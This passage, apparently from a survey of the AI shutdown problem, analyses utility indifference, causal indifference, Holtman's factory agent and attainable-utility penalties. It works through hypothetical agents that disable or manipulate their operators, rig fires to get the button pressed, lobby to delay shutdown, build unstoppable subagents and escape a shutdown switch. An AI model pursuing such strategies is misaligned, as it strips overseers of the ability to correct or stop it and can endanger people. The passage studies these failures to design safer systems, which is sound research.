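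Such gains may be common, because a shutdown mechanism is made of useful things. Carey (2017) studied this with a small game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a design in which an AI system tries to serve a human whose preferences it has to infer. In Carey's game, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's reward function. In half of those cases, the faulty system takes an action that reduces the human's payoff by 50, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. The human's payoff can never exceed 2, so the expected payoff is negative without a working button. With a button that the system must obey and can't avoid, the human can shut down the faulty version, and the expected payoff is 0.9.

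Carey then let the system avoid the situation in which the human could use the button. Following what he calls a very naive reading of indifference, he set its reward for shutting down equal to its expected reward for continuing from that point. If avoiding the situation slightly lowers the system's reward, it stays within reach of the button, and the human can still expect 0.9. If avoiding it slightly raises the reward, perhaps because the system can use the button's materials or computing resources for something else, the system does so, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

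A designer could raise the reward for shutdown to match what the system would earn by avoiding it. The system would then be exactly indifferent, and Carey points out that its choice would often be undefined. In the plant, the equivalent is a harmful plan with a direct gain of exactly 0. This plan and the harmless one are both worth 100, so whether the operators are harmed depends on how the software breaks ties.

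If a rule made the system defer to the human in a tie, there would be little point in giving it autonomy. A system that is exactly indifferent to shutdown is in a tie whenever it could shut down, so it would always defer. Carey left the problem unsolved, but he concluded that a system should have some small incentive to keep its shutdown mechanism, even when much of the rest of its programming is wrong.

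### No reason to keep shutdown working

Exact indifference gives the agent no such incentive. Theorem 6 compares an action that is better on vN with one that is better on vS, perhaps because it preserves the agent's ability to shut down. The agent always takes the first, however small its advantage on vN and however large its loss on vS.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button. If that takes any extra time or computing power, the agent won't do it.

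The same thing happens when the plant agent builds automatic pumps. Suppose making the pumps obey the stop button lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, and S is −1,000 if the pumps keep running after a press.

| | Pumps obey the button | Pumps ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| vN | 99.5 | 100 |
| vS | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, f | 99.5 | 1,100 |
| Value to the agent if someone presses | 99.5 | 100 |

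The compensation rises by enough to offset the whole disaster, plus the 0.5 saved. In Armstrong's version, the agent left the valve off for the same reason. Arbital's *Utility indifference* attributes the fault to the minus sign before the shutdown utility in the compensation term, and gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones around the world. Its designers want it to land the drones before it shuts down. The designers can score a careful shutdown far above one in which the drones fall out of the sky, but the agent will not give up any N beforehand to make a careful shutdown possible.

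This also limits Theorem 3. After a press, the agent chooses the best shutdown available to it, but it may have used the earlier step to make every good shutdown impossible. When Carey and Everitt derived conditions under which indifference leads an agent to obey, they had to assume that nothing the agent did before the request could leave it unable to obey.

The operators in the plant can therefore lose control without anyone hurting them. They still have their button, but the pumps don't respond to it. If the agent builds a subagent that maximizes N without compensation, the subagent would gain the full 30 by disabling the operators. The first agent would not give up any utility to prevent that.

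Soares and colleagues thought this failure would be hard to fix because the agent is supposed to act exactly like an N-maximizer until someone presses the button, and an N-maximizer wouldn't use resources to prepare for shutdown. Requiring subagents to obey therefore conflicts with requiring the agent to maximize N otherwise, unless somebody decides how much N the agent should give up for the sake of shutdown. Setting no limit would be a poor choice, since the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

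Writing S is difficult too. An agent that is putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery the moment someone pressed the button. If it had to take down everything it had built, parts of the agent would need to keep running for hours or days.

### Managing the news

The compensation equals what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. An agent that can arrange when people press the button can therefore raise its own compensation, which Soares and colleagues call "managing the news."

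In one example, N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

Watching: vN = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Building the arm: vN = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so vN is 10. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives 10 in compensation, even though it lost the toss. The arm has no effect on the coin, but the agent would give up any amount less than 5 to build it.

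Armstrong's answer to the similar case of the lottery ticket fails here, because it relied on a random device that operated after the draw.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the problem through a player who has seen a coin land tails and knows that pressing a button pays $50 while leaving it alone pays nothing. Recalculating the compensation as soon as the coin is visible would remove the player's incentive to press, and Soares and colleagues say that longer settings need a separate correction for every partial history. The tiny arm can get around this by reading the coin and pressing the button before the agent has seen the result, because the compensation is then still based on what the agent expected beforehand.

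Dropping the compensation and giving fixed weights to the pressed and unpressed cases doesn't help either. Arbital's page describes an agent that always treats a press as 25% likely, when an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. By the agent's calculation, this cuts the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%.

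Soares and colleagues compare this behavior to evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would be evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and later causal versions of indifference follow that suggestion.

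An agent that uses an arm to press its own button hurts nobody, but an agent that cannot reach the button has to get people to press it. One way is to commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever things go badly. Suppose a batch of the plant's product has a 0.6 probability of coming out well, with a value of 100, and a 0.4 probability of spoiling, with a value of 20, for an average of 68. If the agent rigs the plant to catch fire whenever a batch spoils, and the operators always respond by pressing the button, the plan is worth 100. The agent would therefore give up as much as 32 in value to set this up.

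Concern for people worked well in version A but has almost no effect here. The fire occurs only when somebody presses the button, and N doesn't count in that case. S may include a loss for the injuries, but the compensation cancels it. Suppose the operators miss one fire in twenty and the agent counts an injury as a loss of 40, which was enough to make even the ordinary agent spare the operators in version A. The rigged plan is still worth about 96, and only 1.3 of the shortfall from 100 comes from the injury.

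The agent has a reason to act against its overseers if they would press the button in response to good news. If heads is good news and an arm would press the button when the coin lands heads, the agent gains by removing the arm. If programmers would press it when the agent gets something it rates very highly, the agent gains by altering the programmers so that they no longer would.

Suppose the plant's output has a 0.1 chance of surging to a level worth 300 on N. The surge is dangerous, and the operators always stop it. If there is no surge, the task is worth 100 on N and nobody interrupts.

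| | Harmless plan | Harmful plan, version B | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 90 | 115 | 30 |
| Agent with compensation | 100 | 115 | 20 |

If the agent vents the fumes to disable the operators, it keeps the surge, which raises its average to 120 before subtracting the 5 it loses by venting. The compensation for a press is only 100, because the agent never sees a surge without a press. It therefore loses 200 each time the operators stop a surge. That is an average loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is more than the 5 it loses by venting the fumes.

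In the earlier example, the compensation cancelled the whole gain from removal because the operators pressed the button with probability 0.3 regardless of how well the task was going. Real overseers press it for a reason, and they are most likely to need it when N contains a mistake and the agent is scoring very well on N at people's expense. The compensation fails to cover those presses.

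## Causal indifference and Holtman's factory agent as repairs

Soares and colleagues compensate their agent with the value it expects if nobody presses the button. The agent calculates that value from the cases in which the button stays up, and those cases are better or worse than average if people press it for a reason. Causal indifference instead has the agent calculate what would happen if something outside its control held the button up, or pushed it down, and left everything else unchanged. Jessica Taylor described the method and two of its faults in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016).

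### Setting the request by intervention

A falling barometer is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain. Statisticians call the first kind of reasoning conditioning and the second intervention, and they write an intervention as do(...). In the notation of Carey and Everitt, a causally indifferent agent chooses the policy, or rule for acting in every situation, with the highest total of:

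E(normal reward | do(no shutdown request)) + E(shutdown reward | do(shutdown request))

The agent's first action can change how likely a request is, but the formula leaves out that effect because it sets the request directly in each term. The idea goes back to *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor's post on a proposal by Chris Olah. Its example is an AI that maximizes its reward signal but ignores any effect it has through the program that calculates the signal, so it gains nothing by rewriting the program.

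Using intervention removes the agent's incentive to manage the news. In the coin-toss example, the coin stays fair when the button is held up by intervention, so the toss is worth 5 with or without the tiny arm, and the agent won't give up any utility to build one.

The plan to set the plant on fire after every spoiled batch fails for the same reason. With the button held up, the fires burn and the agent has to count them. If it treats an injury as a loss of 40, the plan is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (20 − 40) = 52, compared with 68 for leaving the plant alone. The compensated agent valued the same plan at about 96.

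Causal intervention also handles operators who press the button because the agent is doing too well. In the surge example, the dangerous surge has a 0.1 chance of happening and is worth 300 to the agent, and the compensated agent still gained 20 by disabling the operators who would have stopped it. A causally indifferent agent values the harmless plan at 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 100 = 120, because the first term of the formula assumes that no request comes even during a surge. Venting the fumes is worth 115, so the agent no longer gains from removing the operators and still bears the direct loss of 5.

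The second term gives the agent a reason to keep shutdown working. The automatic pumps, for example, cost 0.5 more if they obey the stop button, but cause a loss of 1,000 on the shutdown function if they don't.

| | Pumps obey the button | Pumps ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reward, no request | 99.5 | 100 |
| Shutdown reward, request | 0 | −1,000 |
| Total | 99.5 | −900 |

The compensation term cancelled the disaster. Here the disaster counts in full, and the agent builds pumps that obey.

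Getting this requires designers to relax the requirement that the agent otherwise maximize its normal utility. Until the button's state is settled, Taylor's agent pursues a weighted average of its two goals. It also gathers resources early and puts off important decisions, because it will soon learn which goal applies. The weights stay the same however likely a shutdown is. With equal weights, the plant agent would give up 9 points of normal reward for equipment that improved a shutdown by 10, even if the operators pressed the button only once in a thousand runs.

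The weights also don't change when an operator gets up and walks toward the button. A commenter in the discussion of *Maximizing a quantity* wanted an agent that would notice such signs and limit the damage from a coming shutdown without trying to influence the shutdown itself. According to the commenter, Taylor had mentioned a version that does this but is not reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would have reason to change how it makes decisions.

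### A mechanism that imitates an intervention

Taylor shows how a physical device could stand in for the do(...) in the formula. A three-sided die controls a hidden mechanism, and two of its sides each come up with a very small probability ε. On one of these sides, the mechanism stops the button from going down. On the other, it pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die.

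The agent's utility counts only the two rare cases. If the mechanism blocks the button, the agent receives its normal utility times a weight q, and if the mechanism pushes the button, it receives its shutdown utility times 1 − q. Anyone else's attempt to push the button makes no difference in either case, and neither does the agent's, so the agent has no reason to press it or to keep people away from it.

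Because the agent ignores nearly all the probability, it acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with what people want, and it will accept losing bets on whether the button is pressed. Suppose the operators are 99% likely to press it, and a bet adds 2 to the normal score if they don't and subtracts 1 from the shutdown score if they do. With equal weights on the two scores, the agent accepts, although the bet loses 0.97 on average.

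The other consequence brings back the agent's gain from removing its overseers. When a button fails, people try something else. Taylor imagines that they use bombs, which would lower the agent's normal utility in exactly the cases it cares about. The agent therefore prefers to stop them beforehand, for instance by psychological manipulation. If the plant's operators respond to a blocked button by cutting the power 80% of the time, the agent regains 24 of the original 30, as it did with Armstrong's detonator. Telling people not to use other means might help in theory, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic.

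Moving the intervention back from the button to the operators' decision would avoid this problem, because operators who don't want to stop the agent have no reason to cut the power. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* prefers a comparison of this kind, but warns that it allows "infinite improbability drives", in which an agent ties a lucky outcome to the event its reward depends on.

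The point where designers intervene also determines what the agent maintains. The agent has a reason to maintain whatever carries a request onward to shutdown, since broken equipment there lowers the second term, but it has no such reason to maintain anything that comes before the request. If the formula sets the signal arriving at the agent's computer, the wires and the button are unprotected. If it sets the operators' decision, the agent has a reason to keep the wires and the button working, but the operators themselves are unprotected wherever designers intervene.

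### What has to be true for indifference to keep people in control

Carey and Everitt worked out when each form of indifference leaves a human in control. In their model the agent makes a first decision, the human requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision that may or may not lead to an actual shutdown. The human has a separate utility function, on which 0 is neutral. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it has the following properties:

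- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down with probability 1. The definition sets the request by intervention, so it covers requests that would never come in practice.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever the information available to them implies that letting the agent continue is worse, in expectation, than stopping it. The human may also ask more often than that.
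- Caution: shutting down gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. This excludes agents that make themselves so indispensable that nobody can afford to stop them.

An agent with all of these properties gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Obedience alone guarantees very little, because an agent that has killed its operators can still be obedient under this definition if it would shut down when a request arrived.

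Vigilance has to hold with certainty. Carey and Everitt prove that if vigilance can ever lapse, then for any amount of harm, there is a utility function the human might have had under which the agent's policy does that much harm. The definition still tolerates some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and talk people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it as long as the good outweighed the harm.

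Proposition 16 gives conditions under which utility indifference produces a weakly instructable agent, meaning one that obeys every request that actually comes up. Proposition 17 gives conditions under which causal indifference produces a fully instructable agent. In both, the shutdown reward is 0 if the agent shuts down and −k if it doesn't.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
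|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Holds after every first decision that is best for the normal reward, given no request | Holds under the agent's best policy, for every large enough k |
| Ability to obey | Survives every such first decision | Some obedient policy exists |
| Possible requests | Every instruction has a positive probability under every policy | No condition |
| Caution | Holds under every policy | Holds under the agent's best policy |

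The main improvement is in the row on the ability to obey. A utility-indifferent agent may build subagents that nobody can stop, so the proposition has to assume that the agent's best first decision doesn't involve any. Causal indifference only requires that obedience be possible, because a large k will make the agent choose it.

The less often a bad design fails, the larger k must be. For the proof to hold, k must exceed twice the best normal reward, divided by the probability that a disobedient policy ignores a request. With a best reward of 101, this threshold is 202 for a subagent that always ignores requests and 20,200 for one that ignores them one time in a hundred. Any k above the threshold is safe in every case the proof covers, but a smaller k is sometimes enough. For pumps that save 0.5 and ignore one request in a hundred, any k above 50 would do.

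Both propositions depend mainly on their conditions on vigilance. Carey and Everitt call these conditions a bridging assumption because they connect the agent's indifference to a request with the human's ability to make the right one. Each condition assumes that when the agent does what best serves its own objective, the human will still be able to judge it and willing to speak up, but neither formula ensures this.

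Version A of the plant example breaks the assumption. Under the harmless plan, the agent gets 100 if no shutdown request comes and 0 for a clean shutdown if one does, for a total of 100. Venting the fumes gives 101 and 0. The second term is calculated as if a request arrived, even though the operators would be unconscious. The agent would obey that request, so venting doesn't lower the second term. Venting therefore scores higher by its direct gain of 1, and the agent chooses it. In version B, the harmless plan totals 100 and venting totals 95, so the agent leaves the operators alone.

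Dropping the condition on possible requests has a similar limit. Disabled operators can't request anything, so the conditional expectations in utility indifference are undefined. An intervention is always defined, so a causally indifferent agent can evaluate the harmful plan without an error, but in version A it still finds that the plan is better.

Carey and Everitt's own counterexample has the same structure. The agent manipulates the operator before obeying, which leaves the human worse off by 1/4 on average. Manipulation adds a reward γ. For any γ above 0, manipulating and then obeying gives the highest possible score, so the causally indifferent agent picks the same policy as the utility-indifferent one. When the manipulated operator wants a shutdown but fails to ask for it, the human's utility is −4. Carey and Everitt respond with an algorithm that makes vigilance an explicit constraint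 on the agent rather than relying on indifference to preserve it.

### Armstrong and O'Rourke's variants

Armstrong and O'Rourke worked on the general problem of making a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event. In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half of the customers are adults, and the robot can guess from appearance with 2/3 accuracy. A human checks one customer in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it got that customer wrong. The robot gives everybody a wristband because doing so earns it 0.99 per customer, while judging people honestly earns about 0.50.

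One remedy is to base the bar reward on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identification, which nothing the robot does at the door can change. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a policy counterfactual. In the plant, the agent's reward would depend on whether the operators would have pressed the button under the harmless plan, and disabling them couldn't alter that. But the operators' real decisions would no longer affect the reward either. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is no use for letting people actually control an agent.

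The causal counterfactual keeps the real event and relies on rare cases that the agent can neither influence nor recognize in advance. For the concert robot, these are the customers whom a human checks. The robot gains from serving those with valid identification, loses from serving those without, and gets nothing from the bar for the other 99%. Since it can't tell beforehand whom the human will check, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

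The definition limits how much weight these cases can have, because the substitute for the event can never be more probable than the event would be if the agent did everything it could to prevent it. An agent that can disable all its operators can reduce the probability of a press to zero, so the shutdown case has no weight in its reward even before it has hurt anyone. Taylor's die avoids this by occasionally pressing the button without the operators, as long as the agent can't sabotage the mechanism.

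Armstrong and O'Rourke have another method for an agent that should pursue one reward for a while and then change to another. Just after the change, it receives a corrective payment:

payment = best value obtainable from here under the old reward − value the agent will obtain from here under the new reward

The agent then provably behaves optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one afterward. Safe interruptibility is a related method for learning agents.

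### Holtman's car factory

Holtman tested a correction much like this one in a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car is always worth 1. If the agent doesn't interfere, the people finish deliberating and press the button at the end of step 6.

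The agent can also lobby them. In a step spent lobbying, it makes 9 petrol cars instead of 10 and moves the button press earlier or later by a number of steps that Holtman calls the agent's lobbying power. The simulated agent doesn't learn. It has a perfect model of its small world and searches every course of action, which makes it superintelligent within the factory.

Without a correction, any lobbying power leads the agent to delay the button press. Each step of delay lets it build petrol cars worth 20 instead of electric cars worth 10, while each step of lobbying means building one fewer car, a loss of 2. At a power of 1.5, it lobbies in about two of every three steps after the fifth, and the factory reaches the end of its life without anyone pressing the button. At 2.0, it needs to lobby only every second step. At 5.0, four steps of lobbying are enough to keep people from ever deciding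 to press the button.

Holtman first tried changing the rewards. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent stops lobbying if an electric car is worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Someone would have to set this value before starting the agent, because if people waited until the press to choose it, the agent would lobby them about the choice.

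The correction calculates the right amount at the moment of the press:

correction = value from here of carrying on under the normal reward − value from here of acting under the post-press reward

If 19 steps remain, and ignoring the simulation's 10% discount per step, continuing to build petrol cars would be worth 19 × 20 = 380 and switching to electric cars 19 × 10 = 190. The agent receives the difference, 190, for the press. Each remaining step is then worth 20 to it whether or not people stop petrol production, so a step spent lobbying only loses it one car. In runs with lobbying powers from 0.2 to 5.0, the corrected agent builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the press and builds electric cars from then on.

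Because the calculation starts from the situation at the press, the agent isn't compensated for a bet it has already lost. Holtman tested this by adding a gamble that produces either 20 cars in a step or none, along with a free arm that presses the button if the agent loses. An agent with the correction from Soares and colleagues takes the gamble even with a 0.3 chance of winning. Holtman's agent refuses at 0.3 and 0.4, is indifferent at 0.5 and accepts at 0.6, as it would if there were no arm. Because the arm doesn't affect its choice, it still accepts good odds even though the arm will press its button if it loses.

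The agent's corrigibility leads it to make some bad investments, because it plans as if the button press didn't matter even though it knows exactly when the press will come. For example, when it can spend step 6 building an assembly line that doubles petrol car production, it builds the line, and people press the button before the line has made any cars.

### What the factory agent protects

The correction alone gives the agent no reason to protect the button. Holtman tested this by letting the agent press or disable the button in step 3, with a side effect on that step's production. If the side effect reduces output by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone. If output doesn't change, it is indifferent. If output rises by 1%, it either presses or disables the button, and the two score equally in the simulation. That 1% is a tenth of a car, worth 0.2, and the agent will permanently end people's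 ability to stop petrol production to get it. The plant agent in version A makes the same kind of trade when it vents the fumes for a gain of 1.

Holtman proposes making sure that tampering always has some downside for the agent, which he thinks is typically not very difficult. In his example, a remote operations center keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue with its normal reward. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a press of the stop button. To fake the messages, it would have to break the encryption or steal the key from the center, and guards and computer security can make both difficult. He also suggests a "safety zone" around the agent's computer and receiver, where the agent gets a negative reward as soon as any object enters. He concedes that the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

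These measures protect equipment and a cryptographic key, and they protect people only where attacking people would take most of the effort. If the plant used such a center and the fumes disabled its staff, the messages would stop and so would the agent, which is much better than the agent carrying on. But the correction fully compensates the agent for being stopped, so the prospect wouldn't deter it from venting the fumes. If the center sent its messages automatically, the agent wouldn't even stop. Holtman explains in the introduction that a physical barrier is a weak guarantee against an advanced agent because the agent can always create new ways of acting on the world.

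The agent has a reason to protect its reward function, because a successor with different goals would score worse on its current ones. It also has a reason to protect the part that applies after a button press, as long as a press is still possible. But it will delete the correction for a large enough gain. In one run, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars to do this. The agent turns down four cars and accepts six, and then it starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would lead the agent to build defenses against meteorites and give in to anyone who made even a faint threat to rewrite its reward function.

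A second addition gives the agent a reason to keep shutdown working. Before the button is pressed, the agent loses 10,000 whenever an agent with the post-press reward could no longer earn at least 5. In one run, something is going to destroy the factory's ability to build electric cars at step 10, and the agent can prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. With only the correction, the agent lets this happen, but adding the penalty makes it give up the car. When the agent builds a second assembly line run by a subagent, the penalty also makes it choose a subagent that obeys a stop signal over one that costs the same but doesn't.

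Holtman got the same choice of subagent by applying only 90% of the correction, which leaves the agent some stake in what happens after a button press. Armstrong and O'Rourke had suggested applying slightly less than the full correction to make it more stable. In Holtman's run, the incomplete correction also brought back a little lobbying.

The penalty covers only what the post-press reward measures. That reward counts finished cars, so the agent incurs no penalty for an unstoppable subagent that makes only petrol engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to seek control over their subagents anyway, because their plans may change, and his conclusion that the design meets the requirement on subagents relies on this expectation. He proves that the agent behaves as intended before and after a button press, under stated assumptions about its world. For the requirements that the agent neither prevent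 nor cause a press, he relies on the physical measures and on the normal reward itself containing no incentive to interfere with the button.

Holtman found another flaw while trying to complete the proof. The correction subtracts the value of acting under the post-press reward, so the agent gains if that value is low. It can lower the value by building a device that inspects its computer and sabotages electric car production if only the post-press reward is installed there. The real agent always runs the combined reward function, so the device goes off only in the agent's calculation of the subtracted value. This makes the correction larger, and the agent then lobbies for an earlier press to receive it sooner. The repaired version calculates both alternatives as if the combined function were still in the computer, so no device could distinguish them.

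### Bad bets and the narrow problem

Neither repair makes the agent bet sensibly. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes a war between Northland and Southland. In that war, a causally indifferent agent that gives each side's victory equal weight bets on whichever country the courier visits. This saves the fee of 0.1, but the bet has an expected value of only 0.1, while betting on the other country would be worth 0.8. Holtman's agent makes the same kind of bet when it builds an assembly line that it knows it will never use.

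The proof shows that for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes, someone could construct four actions like the courier's for which weak indifference and sane pure betting together produce circular preferences.

A milder indifference condition doesn't avoid the contradiction. Suppose we require only that the agent be indifferent between two actions whenever they are equally good if the event happens and equally good if it doesn't. Let action A be better than action B in both cases, and let a third action, C, have A's payoffs but make the event as likely as B does. An agent that bets sanely prefers C to B, because C has the higher expected utility. The milder condition makes it indifferent between A and C, so if its preferences are consistent, it must also prefer A to B. The milder condition therefore implies weak indifference, which leads to the same contradiction.

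Commenters on the proof disputed whether sane betting is worth having. One proposed that the agent care only about what happens while a switch is on, since nobody wants it to make contingency plans for its own shutdown. The proof's author replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that the switch will stay on. Another commenter said that a corrigible agent shouldn't be indifferent, and should want to shut down when its users want it to. A third answered that if such an agent otherwise preferred to keep running, it would have a reason to influence what its users want, and could do so by deceiving them about how helpful it is.

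The commenter who had imagined a virus that makes people love the AI concluded that a solution needs interventions, and sketched a formula almost identical to Taylor's, with weights that reflect how worried the designers are initially. They acknowledged that no utility function seems to represent such an agent, and left open whether the agent would stay the same if it could modify itself. The formula also doesn't clearly rule out the virus. It removes any advantage the AI gets from people no longer wanting to shut it down, but the virus also raises intelligence sooner than careful trials would, and that advantage counts in full when the formula assumes no shutdown.

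Some defenders of indifference reply that these objections expect too much of it. They argue that indifference already solves the narrow problem of switching an agent from one goal to another without giving it a reason to control the switch, provided the adjustment is calculated from the agent's situation when the button is pressed. One defender gives an example set in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If somebody presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, his pay goes up by £10 to make up for the extra 10 minutes.

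Bob has no reason to press the button or to stop Alice from pressing it, even when there are traffic jams, because the payment is adjusted for them. He also won't spend one extra minute on a route that passes near both places. If Alice is standing in a doorway on the fastest way to the bridge, the payment gives him no reason to wait for her to move.

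## Attainable utility preservation and the off-switch gridworld

An impact penalty could give Bob a reason to wait for Alice to move out of the doorway, because knocking her over would change the world around him. This could work even if nobody had thought to forbid knocking her over.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The paper models agent design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent maximizes it, and the designers correct the function after seeing what went wrong. The correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. A robotic factory assistant with a faulty reward function will sometimes go to the wrong place, which is tolerable, but it should not break expensive equipment or injure workers before the designers correct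 the function.

The agent can't protect the correct goal directly, because nobody has told it what that goal is. But events that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others, and AUP relies on this. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs its products. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore probably keep its ability to pursue the correct one.

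### How the penalty works

Besides its primary reward, R, the agent has a set of auxiliary rewards that it never actually receives. For each auxiliary reward i, the attainable utility Qi(s, a) is the total the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on did whatever was best for that reward. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives k steps from now counts as γ to the power k. The penalty compares each attainable utility with its value if the agent does nothing, an action known as the no-op:

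penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, no-op)|

scale(s) = sum over i of Qi(s, no-op)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and an action raises the attainable utility of one from 10 to 12 and lowers that of the other from 30 to 25. The penalty is 2 + 5 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 30 = 40. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 7 ÷ 40, or about 0.12.

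The penalty is divided by a scale because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 10 doesn't change the best way to pursue each one, but it makes an unscaled penalty ten times as large. Designers can also divide by the penalty for some mild action. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is, and Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designers' belief about how wrong R might be.

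### What the agent's actions are compared with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide any penalty of this kind into a baseline, which is the state used for comparison, and a measure of how far the agent has departed from it. The simplest measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, looks at every possible state and averages the losses:

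relative reachability penalty = average over states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state, 0)

A state that takes N steps to reach has a reachability of γ^N, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. AUP is more general because an auxiliary reward can represent any goal, not only reaching a particular state.

Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for all later changes, including those it didn't cause. In a gridworld (a small simulated world of squares) built by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents that use this baseline with a relative reachability or AUP penalty take the dish off the belt. A similar agent in the plant could have a reason to stop the operators from making irreversible changes.

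The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It removes the incentive to take the sushi but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so every step with an intact vase incurs a penalty. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

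AUP uses stepwise inaction, which compares acting now with doing nothing now, so doing nothing never incurs a penalty. AUP penalizes the agent once for each effect, and the agent has nothing to gain by reversing the effect later.

That removes good offsetting along with the bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door.

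Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment means a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the plant's agent ran the ventilation, and fumes would fill the control room whenever the agent stopped working, the baseline would already include injured operators, so the agent could injure them in some other way with little or no penalty.

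### Why becoming more able also costs the agent

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because designers must also remain able to correct the agent's goal, even though designers wouldn't mind if the agent became better at pursuing the correct goal.

Suppose the agent predicts that doing nothing will lead to shutdown. An agent that has been shut down can attain almost nothing, so escaping shutdown raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. If the penalty counts only decreases, it is zero here, and the agent can hide somewhere in the factory without penalty. If the penalty uses the absolute difference, escaping is one of the most heavily penalized things the agent could do. Causing its own shutdown when nobody planned one is penalized just as heavily, because that lowers the same attainable utilities.

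The drawback of this protection, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that penalizing every difference hinders desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases does.

### When the agent could escape one step later

The formula also has to compare the right futures. Turner and colleagues work through a case with a single auxiliary reward, which pays 1 for every step that the agent is on. The agent will shut down unless it disables a switch within its first two steps. With γ at 0.996, staying on forever is worth:

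1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250

If the agent disables the switch at once, its attainable utility is therefore 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the second, and Turner and colleagues put the value of this at 0.996 × 250 = 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. After scaling, with λ at 0.67, the deduction is less than 0.003. (The figure of 249 leaves out the reward for the idle step. Since the agent is still on during that step, including it would make the two values equal and the penalty zero.)

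The comparison fails because Qi(s, no-op) assumes a single idle step followed by the best pursuit of the auxiliary reward, which here involves disabling the switch. An agent that waited until the second step to disable the switch would face nearly the full penalty, because doing nothing at that point leads to shutdown, but it can avoid the penalty by acting one step earlier.

Turner and colleagues address this by comparing longer sequences, called rollouts. In one, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, which leaves it on with 250 still attainable. In the other, it does nothing throughout and ends up off, with nothing attainable. The penalty is now about 250, which scales to a deduction of about 0.67.

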